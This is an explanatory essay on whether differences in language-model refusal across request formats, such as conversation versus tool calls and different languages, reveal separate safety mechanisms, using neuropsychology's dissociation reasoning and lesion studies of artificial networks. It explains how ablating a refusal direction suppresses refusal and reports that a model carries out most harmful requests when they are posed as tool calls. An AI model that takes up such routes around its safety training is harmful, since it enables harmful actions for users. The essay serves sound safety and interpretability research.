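# Can behavioral dissociations in refusal reveal separate safety mechanisms inside language models?

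## Refusal, request formats and what would count as a separate mechanism

How often large language models refuse harmful requests depends on the format of the request. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The model refused 94% of a set of harmful requests in conversation, but 10% of the same requests when it had to answer with a tool call, which is an instruction for another program to carry out.

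Llama's different refusal rates in conversation and in tool calls could mean that it has a safety mechanism for conversation and that a second one, for tool calls, is missing or broken. Neuropsychologists draw similar inferences about patients who lose one ability and keep another. A single mechanism could also produce both rates, for instance if tool descriptions in the prompt obscured some of the evidence that a request is harmful. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing something about how a model comes to refuse, and about what researchers can measure or switch off inside it.

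### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the size of that text at trillions of tokens for modern systems. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good answers.

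Safety training can use the same procedure, with harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports, drawing on earlier experiments, that a training set with only about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The experiments in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used a larger share of safety data, combining 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset with 16,000 benign ones. Many developers add preference training, in which people compare two answers and the model learns to favor the better one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of such tuning at Meta. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that models refuse a fair amount straight after pretraining, so safety training may amplify an existing tendency.

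A tool call is text with a fixed structure. The developer describes the available functions in the prompt, and the model can reply in prose or write out a function's name and arguments, usually in JSON, a notation made of labelled fields. A call to a weather service might read `{"name": "get_weather", "city": "Ghent"}`. A program outside the model reads this and runs the function. The experiments in *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) included functions for making wire transfers and changing a student's grade. Users can also ask for structured text that no program executes, such as a filled-in form or a table.

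A model refuses a conversational request in words, but it refuses a tool request by not making the harmful call. Researchers therefore have to count refusals differently in the two settings. Rodríguez and colleagues had another language model judge the conversational replies, and they searched the output for the relevant functions to check for tool calls.

Training does not cover all formats equally. Meta's developers found that safety knowledge in English did not readily transfer to other languages, and they collected safety data for each language. They trained Llama 3 to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and a mathematics engine, and to write calls to functions it had never seen, but their safety work on tool use focused on search. Refusal may be weak wherever safety examples were scarce, but Rodríguez and colleagues could not establish which stage of training the gap comes from.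 Knowing the stage would not settle how many mechanisms there are, because scarce examples could leave a second mechanism undeveloped or a shared one poorly connected to tool prompts.

### What researchers can measure and change

Inside the model, each token of the prompt becomes a vector, a list of (typically) thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mistral-7B and 80 in Llama-3.1-70B, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on the token at position $i$ as two additions:

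$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention term comes from several attention heads running in parallel, each of which brings information from the current and earlier tokens to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Studies of refusal mostly look at the position just before the first token of the reply, where the model is about to start either an answer or a refusal.

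Many properties of a text seem to vary along straight lines in this space of activations, and such a line is a direction. The usual way to find one is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on harmful and on harmless requests, record the residual stream at one layer and position, average each group, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

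The dot product $\hat{r}\cdot x$ then gives any new request a score, its projection onto the direction. Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction, and steering adds some multiple $\alpha$ of the direction:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r} \quad \text{(ablation)}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha r \quad \text{(steering)}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of $(5, 4)$ and a harmless mean of $(2, 0)$. Then $r = (3, 4)$, its length is 5, and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A request with activation $(5, 5)$ scores $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$, compared with 6.2 for the harmful mean and 1.2 for the harmless mean. Ablation turns it into $(5, 5) - 7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, which scores zero. Ablation also moves both group means to $(1.28, -0.96)$, so the two groups no longer differ on average at that layer. Steering with $\alpha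 = 1$ moves the harmless mean exactly onto the harmful mean. Researchers also ablate neurons and attention heads by replacing a component's output with zero or its average value and observing what changes.

The term "refusal direction" can refer to two different directions. Arditi and colleagues used it for the harmful-minus-harmless direction, because ablating that direction suppressed refusal and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Rodríguez and colleagues call the same contrast the harm direction, and use "refusal direction" for the difference between harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests it carried out. The two directions tend to be similar. Gupta and colleagues found cosine similarities between them of 0.69 to 0.86 in five models, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Still, a claim that "the refusal direction" weakens in some request format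 could be about either one.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to alter it, through ablation or steering, and see whether the model's behavior changes.

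### Four readings of a format gap

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of refusal across 18 languages, treats a model as refusing when the projection $\hat{r}\cdot x$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. This simple rule helps to distinguish the rival accounts. Suppose the threshold is 3 and a harmful request scores 5 in conversation, so the model refuses. Suppose also that the model doesn't refuse when the same request is made as a tool call.

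The score may have fallen. On the weaker-signal reading, one mechanism handles both formats with the same threshold, but it receives less evidence of harm from the tool prompt, so the request now scores 2. Gupta and colleagues found something like this in Qwen3-14B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-27B, where the signal was weaker with tools but had nearly the same direction as in conversation. In the other two models they studied, Command R 7B and Llama-3.1-70B, the direction differed substantially between formats, which fits this reading less well.

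Alternatively, the score may still be 5 while the threshold for refusal has risen to 6. Behavior alone can't distinguish this different-threshold reading from a weaker signal, because the model complies in both cases. Measuring the model's internal harm score can distinguish them, but only if a score of 5 means the same thing in both formats. It may not, because a long list of tool descriptions shifts the activations in many directions at once, and part of that shift can fall along the harm direction for reasons unrelated to harm.

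On the separate-stages reading, the model first registers that a request is harmful and then produces a refusal, and either step can fail. The main support is *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. If tool calls disturb only the later step, harmfulness should still be detectable in the model's activations when it carries out a harmful request.

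According to the separate-routes reading, refusal in conversation and refusal in tool calls depend on components that can fail independently. If this reading is correct, a researcher could fully disable refusal in either format and leave the other intact, which would not be possible under the other three readings.

| Reading | If researchers remove components behind refusal in one format | If researchers measure internal harm in both formats |
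|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | Refusal falls in that format and holds in the other | No firm prediction; harm may read the same in both |
| Separate stages | Refusal falls in both; the harm score survives if the components belong to the later step | If the later step fails, harm reads high even where the model complies |
| Weaker signal | Refusal falls in both, sooner where the signal is weaker | Harm reads lower where the model refuses less; at equal scores, refusal is equally common |
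| Different threshold | Refusal falls in both, sooner where the threshold is higher | Harm reads about the same; at equal scores, refusal is rarer where the threshold is higher |

Removal experiments are hard to interpret mainly because removal is seldom complete, so refusal can end "sooner" in one format than in another, as in the table. For example, a request might score 5 in conversation and 3.5 as a tool call, with a refusal threshold of 3 in both. An ablation that lowers every score by one point then ends refusal in the tool call but not in conversation. This looks like damage to a mechanism for tool calls, even though both formats use the same mechanism. A double dissociation, in which another ablation ends refusal in conversation but not in the tool call, would be better evidence for separate routes.

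More than one of these readings can be true at once. A higher threshold is one way for the later of two stages to go wrong, and a model could have partly separate routes with a weaker signal in one of them. Language, which also counts as a format here, is an example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a refusal direction taken from English also works in other languages, which suggests one shared mechanism. Yet Ifebi and colleagues still found two kinds of failure. In languages with moderately little training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, probes could still detect harm well, but too little of the signal reached the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, probe accuracy fell towards chance in the late layers, so the harm signal had largely disappeared before any threshold could matter.

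The word "separate" is also ambiguous. Millière and Buckner, drawing on the philosophy of science, define a mechanism as parts, their interactions, and the organization through which they produce a phenomenon. Two mechanisms could differ in their components (neurons and attention heads), in the variables they carry (such as harmfulness and the tendency to refuse), or in the steps at which they act. One kind of difference does not imply another. A single neuron can add a vector with parts along both the harm and refusal directions, so two variables may share all their components. Two disjoint sets of neurons can also write the same variable into the residual stream.

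Joad and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they derived directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. But steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. The model therefore had many refusal variables by geometry but only one by effect on the decision to refuse. Anyone claiming that tool calls have a separate safety mechanism needs to specify whether they mean a separate direction or a separate effect on that decision, because counting neurons and comparing directions can give different answers about the same model.

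## How dissociations are used to infer separate systems, and when a single system explains them

Llama's refusal rates of 94% in conversation and 10% in tool calls form a single dissociation, in which performance fails on one task but not on another. In 1825 the physician Bouillaud held that two activities are functionally separate if each can break down without the other, according to *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003). Psychologists have since found several ways this inference can fail. Most concern the logic of the comparison, so they apply to any system that researchers know mainly through its behavior.

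### Teuber's argument for the reverse case

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the argument its modern form in 1955. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces it to a question about the temporal lobes. Damage to both lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes would seem to serve vision and not touch. Teuber pointed out that they might serve both, with vision more vulnerable to damage there.

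Karl Lashley reported that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze they had already learned after losing more than 15% of the cortex, regardless of which part. They could still run a simpler maze after losing up to 50%. A rat missing 30% of its cortex would therefore struggle in the complex maze and succeed in the simpler one, although no part of the cortex was dedicated to either.

Teuber wanted a second patient, with damage in a different place, who could discriminate by sight but not by touch. If the same tissue served both abilities and vision were just more fragile, damage bad enough to impair touch should also impair vision. He called the pair of cases a double dissociation and said "conclusive proof" would require it. Lawrence Weiskrantz, an early commentator, replied that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty, but he considered the argument pragmatic and no less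 valuable for that.

Teuber wanted to locate each function in the brain. The cognitive neuropsychologists who adopted his method in the 1960s wanted to identify the mind's components, and they no longer required the two patients to have injuries in different places.

### HM and KF

Their best-known pair of cases concerns memory. The dominant theory in the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory well. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, he could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was intact. He could repeat six digits forward and five backward. According to the theory, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and something more, so HM could have lost only the additional part.

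*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes KF, a patient who had suffered a severe injury to the left side of the head. When KF heard two digits, he could recall only the first, and he also did poorly with letters and words. Yet he learned new pairs of words at a normal rate. Under the theory of the time, anyone with such a poor short-term memory should also have had a poor long-term memory. Shallice later recalled that when Warrington first suggested otherwise, he told her it was "theoretically impossible".

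Memory researchers then had reason to prefer models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken words. On such a model, KF's injury damaged the short-term store, while HM's surgery removed components that only long-term memory needs. *The Fractionation of Human Memory* describes other patients like each man, and another test that separates the two groups. Healthy people who recall a list of words do especially well on the last few. Amnesic patients keep this advantage but do very badly on the earlier words, whereas patients with KF's kind of deficit tend to lose it.

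Davies sets out three assumptions that psychologists have to make to infer how healthy memory works from two injured patients. The first, modularity, is that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. The second, subtractivity, is that an injury can impair or delete components but cannot add any, so a patient who finds a workaround has to build it from components he already had. The third, universality, is that all healthy people have the same components. If they did not, HM's and KF's memories might have been organized differently before their injuries, and comparing them would reveal little about anyone else's. Subtractivity describes ablation in a language model fairly well, but it describes further training poorly because training can add things as well as remove them.

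### How one resource produces opposite patterns

A patient who can read common words but not rare ones has a single dissociation, but this doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read. Shallice called such a case a resource artifact. He assumed that damage reduces the amount of some resource a system has, and that performance never improves as the resource shrinks. Within one system, performance on one task can still fall much faster than on another. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) gives resource differences as an example of the artifacts that threaten inferences from single patients.

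Shallice found that double dissociations are also open to this problem, though psychologists had thought them immune. Two patients could have damage to a single system that serves both tasks. Patient A has mild damage and scores 95% on task 1 and 70% on task 2. Patient B has severe damage and scores 20% on task 1 and 30% on task 2. A's better task is task 1 and B's is task 2, so the two have opposite patterns.

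One resource can produce this. Suppose the score on task 2 equals the percentage of the resource that remains, while the score on task 1 follows an S-shaped curve, changing little under moderate damage and then falling sharply.

| Resource remaining | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% (patient A) | 95% | 70% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 30% (patient B) | 20% | 30% |
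| 10% | 3% | 10% |

The two curves cross when a little under 40% of the resource remains. Patients somewhat above that point do better on task 1, and patients below it do better on task 2. But patient A does better than patient B on both tasks, as a patient with more of a single resource should. The shapes of the curves produce the opposite patterns, so a second system isn't needed to explain them.

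Bates and colleagues construct a similar case from two patients who have lost 25% and 70% of the same capacity. Performance on one task declines in proportion to the loss, while performance on another hardly changes until about 30% of the capacity is gone. They add that researchers often assume proportional decline, although it is fairly rare in studies of attention and performance. Tasks therefore normally decline along differently shaped curves, and opposite patterns should not be surprising when two patients differ a lot in severity.

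Refusal rates are scores of the same sort. If one language model refused 95% of harmful requests in conversation and 70% as tool calls, and another refused 20% and 30%, the first might have a stronger version of the same safety mechanism.

### What a crossover excludes

Now change one number. Patient B still scores 20% on task 1 but scores 85% on task 2, where A scored 70%. A beats B on task 1, and B beats A on task 2. This is a crossover, and a single resource cannot produce it. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the amounts of the resource that A and B have left, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the curves that turn resource into performance on each task. The curves may have any shape, as long as they never fall when the resource increases. Then

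$$g_1(r_A) > g_1(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A > r_B, \qquad g_2(r_B) > g_2(r_A) \;\Rightarrow\; r_B > r_A.$$

A would need both more and less of the resource than B.

The scores in this argument are true levels of performance, which a test only estimates. Many neuropsychologists have instead required that each patient score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Suppose the normal range starts at 85 out of 100 on both tasks. Patient A scores 99 on task 1 and 84 on task 2, while patient B scores 20 and 86. They meet the requirement for a double dissociation, but their scores on task 2 differ by only two items out of a hundred, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about five. Perhaps both have a true score of 85 on task 2, because performance on that task levels off there while performance on task 1 keeps falling. A single resource would then be enough to explain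 both patients' scores.

In *Wanted*, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003) proposed that a dissociation should also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores. This rules out patients whose scores fall just on either side of a cutoff. A and B still meet the requirement, because each patient's two scores differ widely. The results exclude a single resource only when A scores significantly higher than B on one task and significantly lower on the other.

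A gap between two scores is also more surprising when the tests are strongly correlated. Suppose a patient scores half a standard deviation above average on one test and half a standard deviation below on another. If the tests are uncorrelated, this gap is only 0.7 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, which is unremarkable. If their correlation is 0.9, the gap is 2.2 times that standard deviation, which is unusual even though both scores are ordinary. In two large samples of neurological patients, Bates and colleagues found that methods that ignore correlations could miss many dissociated cases, especially when the two measures were closely related.

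Even a reliable crossover leaves more than one explanation standing. Two modules might both serve both tasks, but to different degrees. Suppose that

$$T_1 = 0.8\,M_1 + 0.2\,M_2, \qquad T_2 = 0.2\,M_1 + 0.8\,M_2,$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the percentages of each module that still work. If A has lost half of $M_2$, A scores 90 on task 1 and 60 on task 2. If B has lost half of $M_1$, B scores 60 and 90. The result is a crossover, although neither task has a module of its own. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, offers an everyday equivalent. One athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin and another has blisters from putting the shot. Each has trouble with one event and not with the other, because the blisters are in different places, yet both events use the whole hand.

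Shallice also described a crossover in a system with no relevant modules. One patient sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the center of gaze but not at 15, and another has the reverse problem. Damage affecting two different parts of the visual field is enough to explain this. The cells that handle the two positions are in different places, but it makes little sense to assign them to separate systems.

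A dissociation in refusal could also arise from different thresholds on a single harm signal. Suppose two language models each give a harmful request an internal harm score of 5, whether it appears in conversation or as a tool call. The first model refuses above 3 in conversation and above 6 in tool calls, and the second refuses above 6 in conversation and above 3 in tool calls. The first then refuses only in conversation and the second only in tool calls, which is a complete crossover, even though each model uses one measure of harm for both formats. A crossover between models would therefore be evidence against a single overall level of safety, but it would not favor separate routes to refusal over different thresholds.

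### Reversed association and state-trace analysis

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, concluded that neither single nor double dissociations are sound evidence for more than one process. They argued that a single process can produce either, and that the usual reasoning also assumes selective influence, roughly that each experimental change affects only one process. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, meaning a non-monotonic relation between two tasks, one that rises in some places and falls in others.

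Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence* that a reversed association requires two comparisons, which may share a condition. Performance on the two tasks changes in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in the other. The second comparison alone, called a crossover, is enough to rule out a single underlying process if researchers know that more of that process always improves both scores, but often they don't know this. For example, greater general caution would make a model refuse more harmful requests and be less helpful on harmless ones. This single variable would always move the two scores in opposite directions, so researchers could infer that something else was involved only if another comparison showed both scores moving in the same direction.

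State-trace analysis puts this idea on a graph. Researchers plot performance on one task against performance on the other, with one point for each patient or experimental condition. If a single variable $\theta$ lies behind both scores, then $t_1 = g_1(\theta)$ and $t_2 = g_2(\theta)$. When both functions are strictly monotonic, the first can be inverted, which gives

$$t_2 = g_2\big(g_1^{-1}(t_1)\big).$$

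The variable no longer appears, and the points must lie on one monotonic curve. The points from the earlier table, (20, 30), (69, 50) and (95, 70), lie on a rising curve. A patient at (50, 85) would not fit, because the curve would have to fall from there to (69, 50). Such a patient would mean that at least two variables differ among the patients, provided that the scores are accurate and that more of the variable never makes performance worse.

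The method uses only the order of the scores, which is useful because equal changes in a score need not reflect equal changes in whatever underlies it. A fall in refusal from 94% to 84% might correspond to a very different loss of safety than a fall from 50% to 40%. If an intervention lowered refusal by 40 points in conversation and by 5 in tool calls, the difference would therefore be weak evidence for separate systems under this method, since both rates fell.

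Two variables are not necessarily two independent processes. Kadlec and van Rooij show this with processes $p_1$ and $p_2$, where $p_2 = -p_1^2$, so that strengthening the first weakens the second. Performance on one task is their sum, $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises from 0 to 0.25 as $p_1$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as $p_1$ reaches 1. If performance on another task depends on $p_1$ alone and rises with it throughout, the two tasks show a reversed association, even though neither process changes without the other. A reversed association in refusal would therefore not establish separate routes, because those require components that can fail independently.

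### Variables and systems

The psychologist Gregory Ashby has long objected to using state-trace plots to count mental systems. He wrote the latest version of his argument, *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022), with Donald Bamber, who introduced the method in 1979. They consider it the best available way to count the parameters that vary across tasks, but argue that counting parameters is different from counting systems.

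Their illustration is a cannonball fired across a flat plain. An experimenter varies the angle of the barrel, the amount of powder and the weight of the ball, and records the ball's greatest height, its time in the air and the distance it covers. Two parameters, the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds as it leaves the barrel, account for all three measurements. People who agree on this physics could still disagree about how many processes are involved. One person might count a single process, because Newton's laws cover the whole flight. Another might count two, one that sets the ball's initial speed and one that sets its direction. It would be just as reasonable to distinguish vertical motion, which gravity affects, from horizontal motion, which it does not.

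Ashby and Bamber then define a single-system model as one in which any small parameter change that alters performance on one task also alters it on the other. In a multiple-systems model, some changes affect only one task. This is close to the difference between one shared route to refusal and separate routes. Ashby and Bamber prove that either kind of model can produce any state-trace plot, unless the plot contains a horizontal or vertical stretch. On such a stretch, performance on one task changes while performance on the other stays exactly the same, which cannot happen in a single-system model as they define it.

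That exception is hard to use in practice to find a component that affects refusal in only one format. Distinguishing a flat line from a very shallow slope takes a large sample, as Ashby and Bamber concede. A score can also stay flat because it is already near its maximum or minimum. Patients often score almost perfectly on a well-practiced task until they have lost a good deal of capacity. Llama's refusal rate for tool calls is only 10%, so damage to a shared mechanism could hardly reduce it further, even if refusal in conversation collapsed.

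They also object to the demand for a monotonic curve. For example, people might sort objects by size in one task, and by size and brightness together in another. The only variable is the share of their attention that goes to size. As that share grows from zero to all of it, performance on the first task keeps improving, while performance on the second improves until attention is split equally and then declines. Plotting the second task's performance against the first's therefore gives a curve that rises and then falls, and researchers who insist on a monotonic curve would wrongly infer two variables.

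Dunn and colleagues had answered an earlier form of these objections. They agreed that no plot can reveal the number of systems, and thought no statistical method could either, because psychologists have never settled what a system is. But they considered the number of hidden variables an empirical question, which state-trace plots address. They also argued that if a score rises and then falls as the quantity it supposedly measures increases, it is a poor measure and researchers should find a better one. This reply is convincing for tests of memory strength, but less convincing for attention, because too much attention can hurt performance.

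Ashby had argued that ten dissociations could together be strong evidence for multiple systems if a multiple-systems theory predicted all of them in advance and no known single-system theory could explain them. Dunn and colleagues countered that no number of dissociations supports multiple systems if each is consistent with a single curve. Ashby and Bamber show that a monotonic plot is compatible with any number of single dissociations. Ashby is right that successful predictions count in a theory's favor, but how much they count depends on whether someone has seriously tried to build a single-system theory that explains the same results. A long list of formats in which language models fail to refuse would be weak evidence for separate mechanisms if one harm signal of varying strength could explain every item.

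### Proof or best explanation

Some psychologists doubt that double dissociations are much evidence for separate systems. Chater imagines two people, one allergic to prawns and the other to peanuts. A scientist who knew nothing of anatomy might infer that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. People digest both with the same system, apart from some late chemical details. So even an extreme dissociation can reflect a tiny difference between two tasks.

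A double dissociation may even come entirely from how people work around an injury, rather than from how they normally do the tasks. In another of Chater's examples, people normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it. Someone with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The tasks dissociate in both directions even though they normally use the same limbs. Chater similarly argues that brain imaging can show separate spots of activity during two tasks that share almost all their machinery.

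*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) reports on systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically fail to reveal the modules a system has.

Van Orden, Pennington and Stone, whom Davies places among the influential critics, argue that researchers already assume modules exist when they choose cases to search for dissociations. The ideal is a pure case, a patient with only one deficit. Psychologists cannot agree on what makes a case pure, so they keep adding criteria, and each new dissociation can lead them to split a module again. Researchers studying refusal could make the same mistake if they inferred a separate mechanism for every format or language in which a model refuses differently, such as tool calls, JSON, Turkish and Yoruba.

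Selective reporting can also make one system look like two. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) obtained opposite patterns from random damage to a single network. They also point out that most patients with head injuries show nothing of special interest. Journals publish the unusual cases. Suppose that 1% of injuries to a single system produce some striking pattern by chance. Finding the pattern in the only patient examined is informative, but a doctor who examines 300 patients has a 95% chance of finding at least one such case ($1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$), even if no second system exists. The same arithmetic applies to a researcher who tries 300 ablations on a language model and reports the most selective.

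Davies accepts that a double dissociation never proves that separate modules exist, but he denies that cognitive neuropsychology ever depended on such proof. He argues that no explanatory theory in any science follows deductively from its evidence. Psychologists also draw conclusions from reaction times, he notes, and nobody writes papers dismissing those as evidence. On his account, a dissociation supports an inference to the best explanation. How much it favors one theory over another depends on how well each explains it and on what else is known.

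KF, for example, contradicted a definite prediction of the older theory of memory. The patient GR did the same for a theory of reading. Psychologists had believed that readers must turn print into sound before they can grasp its meaning. After a missile injury, GR read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". He got none of the sounds in "guilty" right, yet he had clearly understood something about the word. A theory with a direct route from print to meaning could explain his errors, but the prevailing theory could not. Chater, despite his doubts, agrees that even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint when a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it.

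The two camps therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The critics have shown that no pattern of behavior guarantees separate systems, and Davies does not dispute this. The strength of the evidence in a given case depends on whether rival explanations can also account for it. HM and KF are fairly strong evidence for separate systems because their scores cross over by wide margins, the theory that KF contradicted was a serious one, and other patients show the same deficits. Llama's 94% and 10% are much weaker evidence because all four interpretations of a format gap can explain them.

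Davies sees some value in Teuber's original requirement because knowing where the damage lies can strengthen the inference. If two patients have injuries in different places, it is harder to argue that they differ only in how badly one system is damaged. Neuropsychologists can't choose their patients' injuries or repeat an injury in the same brain to check whether the result was a fluke. Researchers who damage an artificial network can choose the site and severity. Juola and Plunkett noted that they can also damage the same network repeatedly and report how it usually breaks down, instead of describing a few remarkable cases.

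## Damage experiments on artificial networks

Researchers can inspect every connection in an artificial network, so they can damage it, observe a dissociation, and then check whether the network contains separate systems. Psychologists first did this with small networks, often to settle arguments about reading. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models with billions of parameters.

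### Two reading disorders and two routes

KT, a patient with surface dyslexia, could read every regular word and every made-up word on a test, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "tint". WB, a patient with phonological dyslexia, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones.

According to the dual-route account of reading, KT lost a module that looks up whole words, as in a dictionary, and WB lost a separate module that converts letters to sounds by rule. But Bullinaria points out in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) that many different sets of modules could explain the same two cases, including modules that work one after the other.

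Connectionist networks, small neural networks that psychologists use to model mental abilities, made the rule module look less natural. A typical one has input units for letters, output units for speech sounds, and a layer of hidden units in between. Training adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections. A network trained on both regular and irregular words learns to pronounce them all through a single route. After damage, it shows surface dyslexia much as patients do and makes the same errors, mostly pronouncing irregular words as if they were regular.

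The network makes these errors because training on one word changes connections that other words also use. Bullinaria gave a partly trained network extra training on single words. Training on "dint" improved its reading of "tint", training on "pint" made it worse, and training on "comb" made little difference. Over a whole vocabulary, the changes that regular words require add up, while those that irregular words require partly cancel out.

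Each output unit $i$ adds up the signals it receives for a word $P$:

$$S_i(P) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,h_j(P),$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection. Bullinaria counted an output as correct if this sum was beyond 2.2 in the right direction. Regular words end training further past that threshold than equally common irregular words. In a large network, removing random connections has about the same effect as multiplying every sum by a fraction $\alpha$. Suppose a regular word has a sum of 10 and an irregular word has a sum of 4. The irregular word fails once $\alpha$ drops below 0.55, but the regular word survives until $\alpha$ drops below 0.22.

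General damage of this kind therefore affects the irregular word first at any severity, which is why Bullinaria's single-route reading networks reproduced KT's disorder but not WB's. One route can produce KT's pattern, so KT alone would be poor evidence for two routes. The main evidence for a second route is WB's disorder.

### A double dissociation from two sites in one network

Another pair of patients made errors of meaning when they read aloud, such as reading "forest" as "tree", which is the main symptom of deep dyslexia. PW read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, and a single resource cannot explain this crossover.

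Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, tested whether a network without a separate part for each kind of word could produce both patterns. Their network mapped spelling to meaning and meaning to sound. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with 10 hidden units at each step. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled an approximate meaning towards the nearest learned one. They trained the network on 40 words and gave the concrete words more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

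Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections into the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. A concrete word has many features that support one another, so the clean-up units can often restore its meaning from a poor first guess. An abstract word has few such features, so it depends more on an accurate signal from the letters.

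In a 1995 paper, Plaut called this a double dissociation without modularity, because every word used both sites and neither site was dedicated to concrete or abstract words. Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call the two sites "modules". The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word for systems that are innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while the psychologist Max Coltheart defined it without requiring any of these properties. Bullinaria would prefer researchers to describe their networks without using the word.

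The dispute matters less if researchers state what they expect to happen when they remove part of a network. Separate routes can fail independently, but Plaut and Shallice's network has no separate routes for its two kinds of words. A language model might be organized the same way even if one ablation mainly reduced its refusals in conversation and another mainly reduced its refusals in tool calls. The two formats would then depend on the same components to different degrees.

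It is also unclear how typical the human cases are. By 1993 researchers had described more than 30 people with deep dyslexia, and poor reading of abstract words was one of the usual symptoms. CAV was the only patient Plaut and Shallice knew of who read abstract words better than concrete ones. Plaut later compared many lesions of equal size in the network and concluded that their varied effects were a reason for caution about single cases.

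### Opposite patterns that disappear in larger networks

Plaut and Shallice damaged two different places in their network. Bullinaria and Nick Chater asked in 1995 whether opposite patterns could also come from damage to a fully distributed network, in which many units help process every item. Some early simulations suggested they could, but those networks were very small.

In a small network, one hidden unit can determine whether the answer to a particular item is correct. Suppose an output unit needs a total above 2.2 and receives 8 from one hidden unit and −5 from another, for a total of 3. Removing the first unit lowers the total to −5 and makes the answer wrong, while removing the second raises it to 8, further above the threshold. Another item may depend on these units in the opposite way, so two random lesions can easily produce opposite patterns of errors. Each unit then behaves like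 a module for a few items, even though the network isn't divided into parts with distinct psychological functions.

If a hundred units instead contribute about 0.03 each, losing any one of them makes almost no difference. Bullinaria measured this by dividing each contribution by the total it feeds into. Many single contributions were larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in a network with 100. He warns that avoiding this dependence on single units can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

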